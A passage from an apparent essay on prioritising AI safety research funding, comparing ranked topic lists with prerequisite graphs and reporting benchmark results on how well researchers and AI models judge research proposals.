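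Good measurement is therefore a prerequisite for all ten problems, even though the problems don't require one another. This may make the evaluation topics near the top of O'Brien and colleagues' survey more valuable than their scores indicate. If agents can use few resources to reduce any failure that people can measure well, each new set of benchmarks makes another problem easier to solve. This inference rests on ten well-studied failures and may not apply to problems such as supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

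Automating research also affects what people should work on. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that exciting directions far outnumber the researchers available to pursue them. If agents take over the well-measured problems, people will have more time for problems without benchmarks, where success is harder to recognise and the choice of direction matters more.

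### How well people and models judge proposals

Both formats depend on someone's judgement of what is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that judgement by having ten safety researchers score 135 AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers rated each proposal from 1 to 5.

At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher reported strong confidence in a revised judgement, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Agreement on these was about 77%, but they include only choices that at least one person found clear.

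The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark's labels 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. More reasoning raised its overall score from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

These results are a reason for caution about rankings such as the one from the 2025 survey. Its respondents had more specialised knowledge of their topics, but they didn't discuss their ratings with each other, and often only three or four people rated a topic. A funder could improve such a survey by having experts discuss their scores in pairs and report their confidence.

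Baig and colleagues attribute 21% of disagreements to differences in how researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty, and 23% to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal. The probability of an arrow also depends on expectations about facts, so drawing a graph won't remove the factual disagreements. It might make them easier to find, because two people can each estimate the same arrow, whereas a single score combines each person's views on everything.

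AI models may be more useful for filling in a list than for planning a sequence of work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models, based on research published up to 2025, with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers rated the ideas that matched no human paper lowest, so most of those ideas were probably weak rather than overlooked. *rTaste* (2026) found that research agents are worse at judging their own proposals than at producing them. The agents' forecasts of results beat a simple base rate, but reading and searching for more information didn't measurably improve the forecasts. Neither benchmark tested how well models identify prerequisites, so their ability to build a prerequisite graph remains unknown.

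### Which decisions each format suits

None of these studies compares funders who used a list with funders who used a graph, so any advice about choosing between them is partly inference. The evidence for using a list is strongest when people can measure the problems separately and have the resources to attempt them together, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. A list also suits an open call for proposals, because applicants may know about dependencies that the funder doesn't. The evidence is much weaker for using a list to rank large, uncertain programmes, because the survey shows what a few experts thought, and TASTE shows how easily such judgements can differ.

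A graph is more useful when a funder has to decide which of two expensive projects should come first, or is about to cut a topic with a low score. Before cutting interpretability foundations, for example, the funder should ask the people who build monitors whether they expect to need it. Before giving a larger budget to a topic with low tractability, the funder should ask whether the topic needs more money or needs another result first. This advice follows from the arithmetic and hasn't been tested in practice.

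A graph can also help a funder decide which experiment to pay for first. In the worked example, suppose a test could establish whether the arrow from A to B is real. If *p* is 0.2, the test raises the expected value of the funder's choice from 10 points to 11.6. If *p* is 0.9, the test adds only 0.2 points, because the funder will almost certainly choose A anyway.
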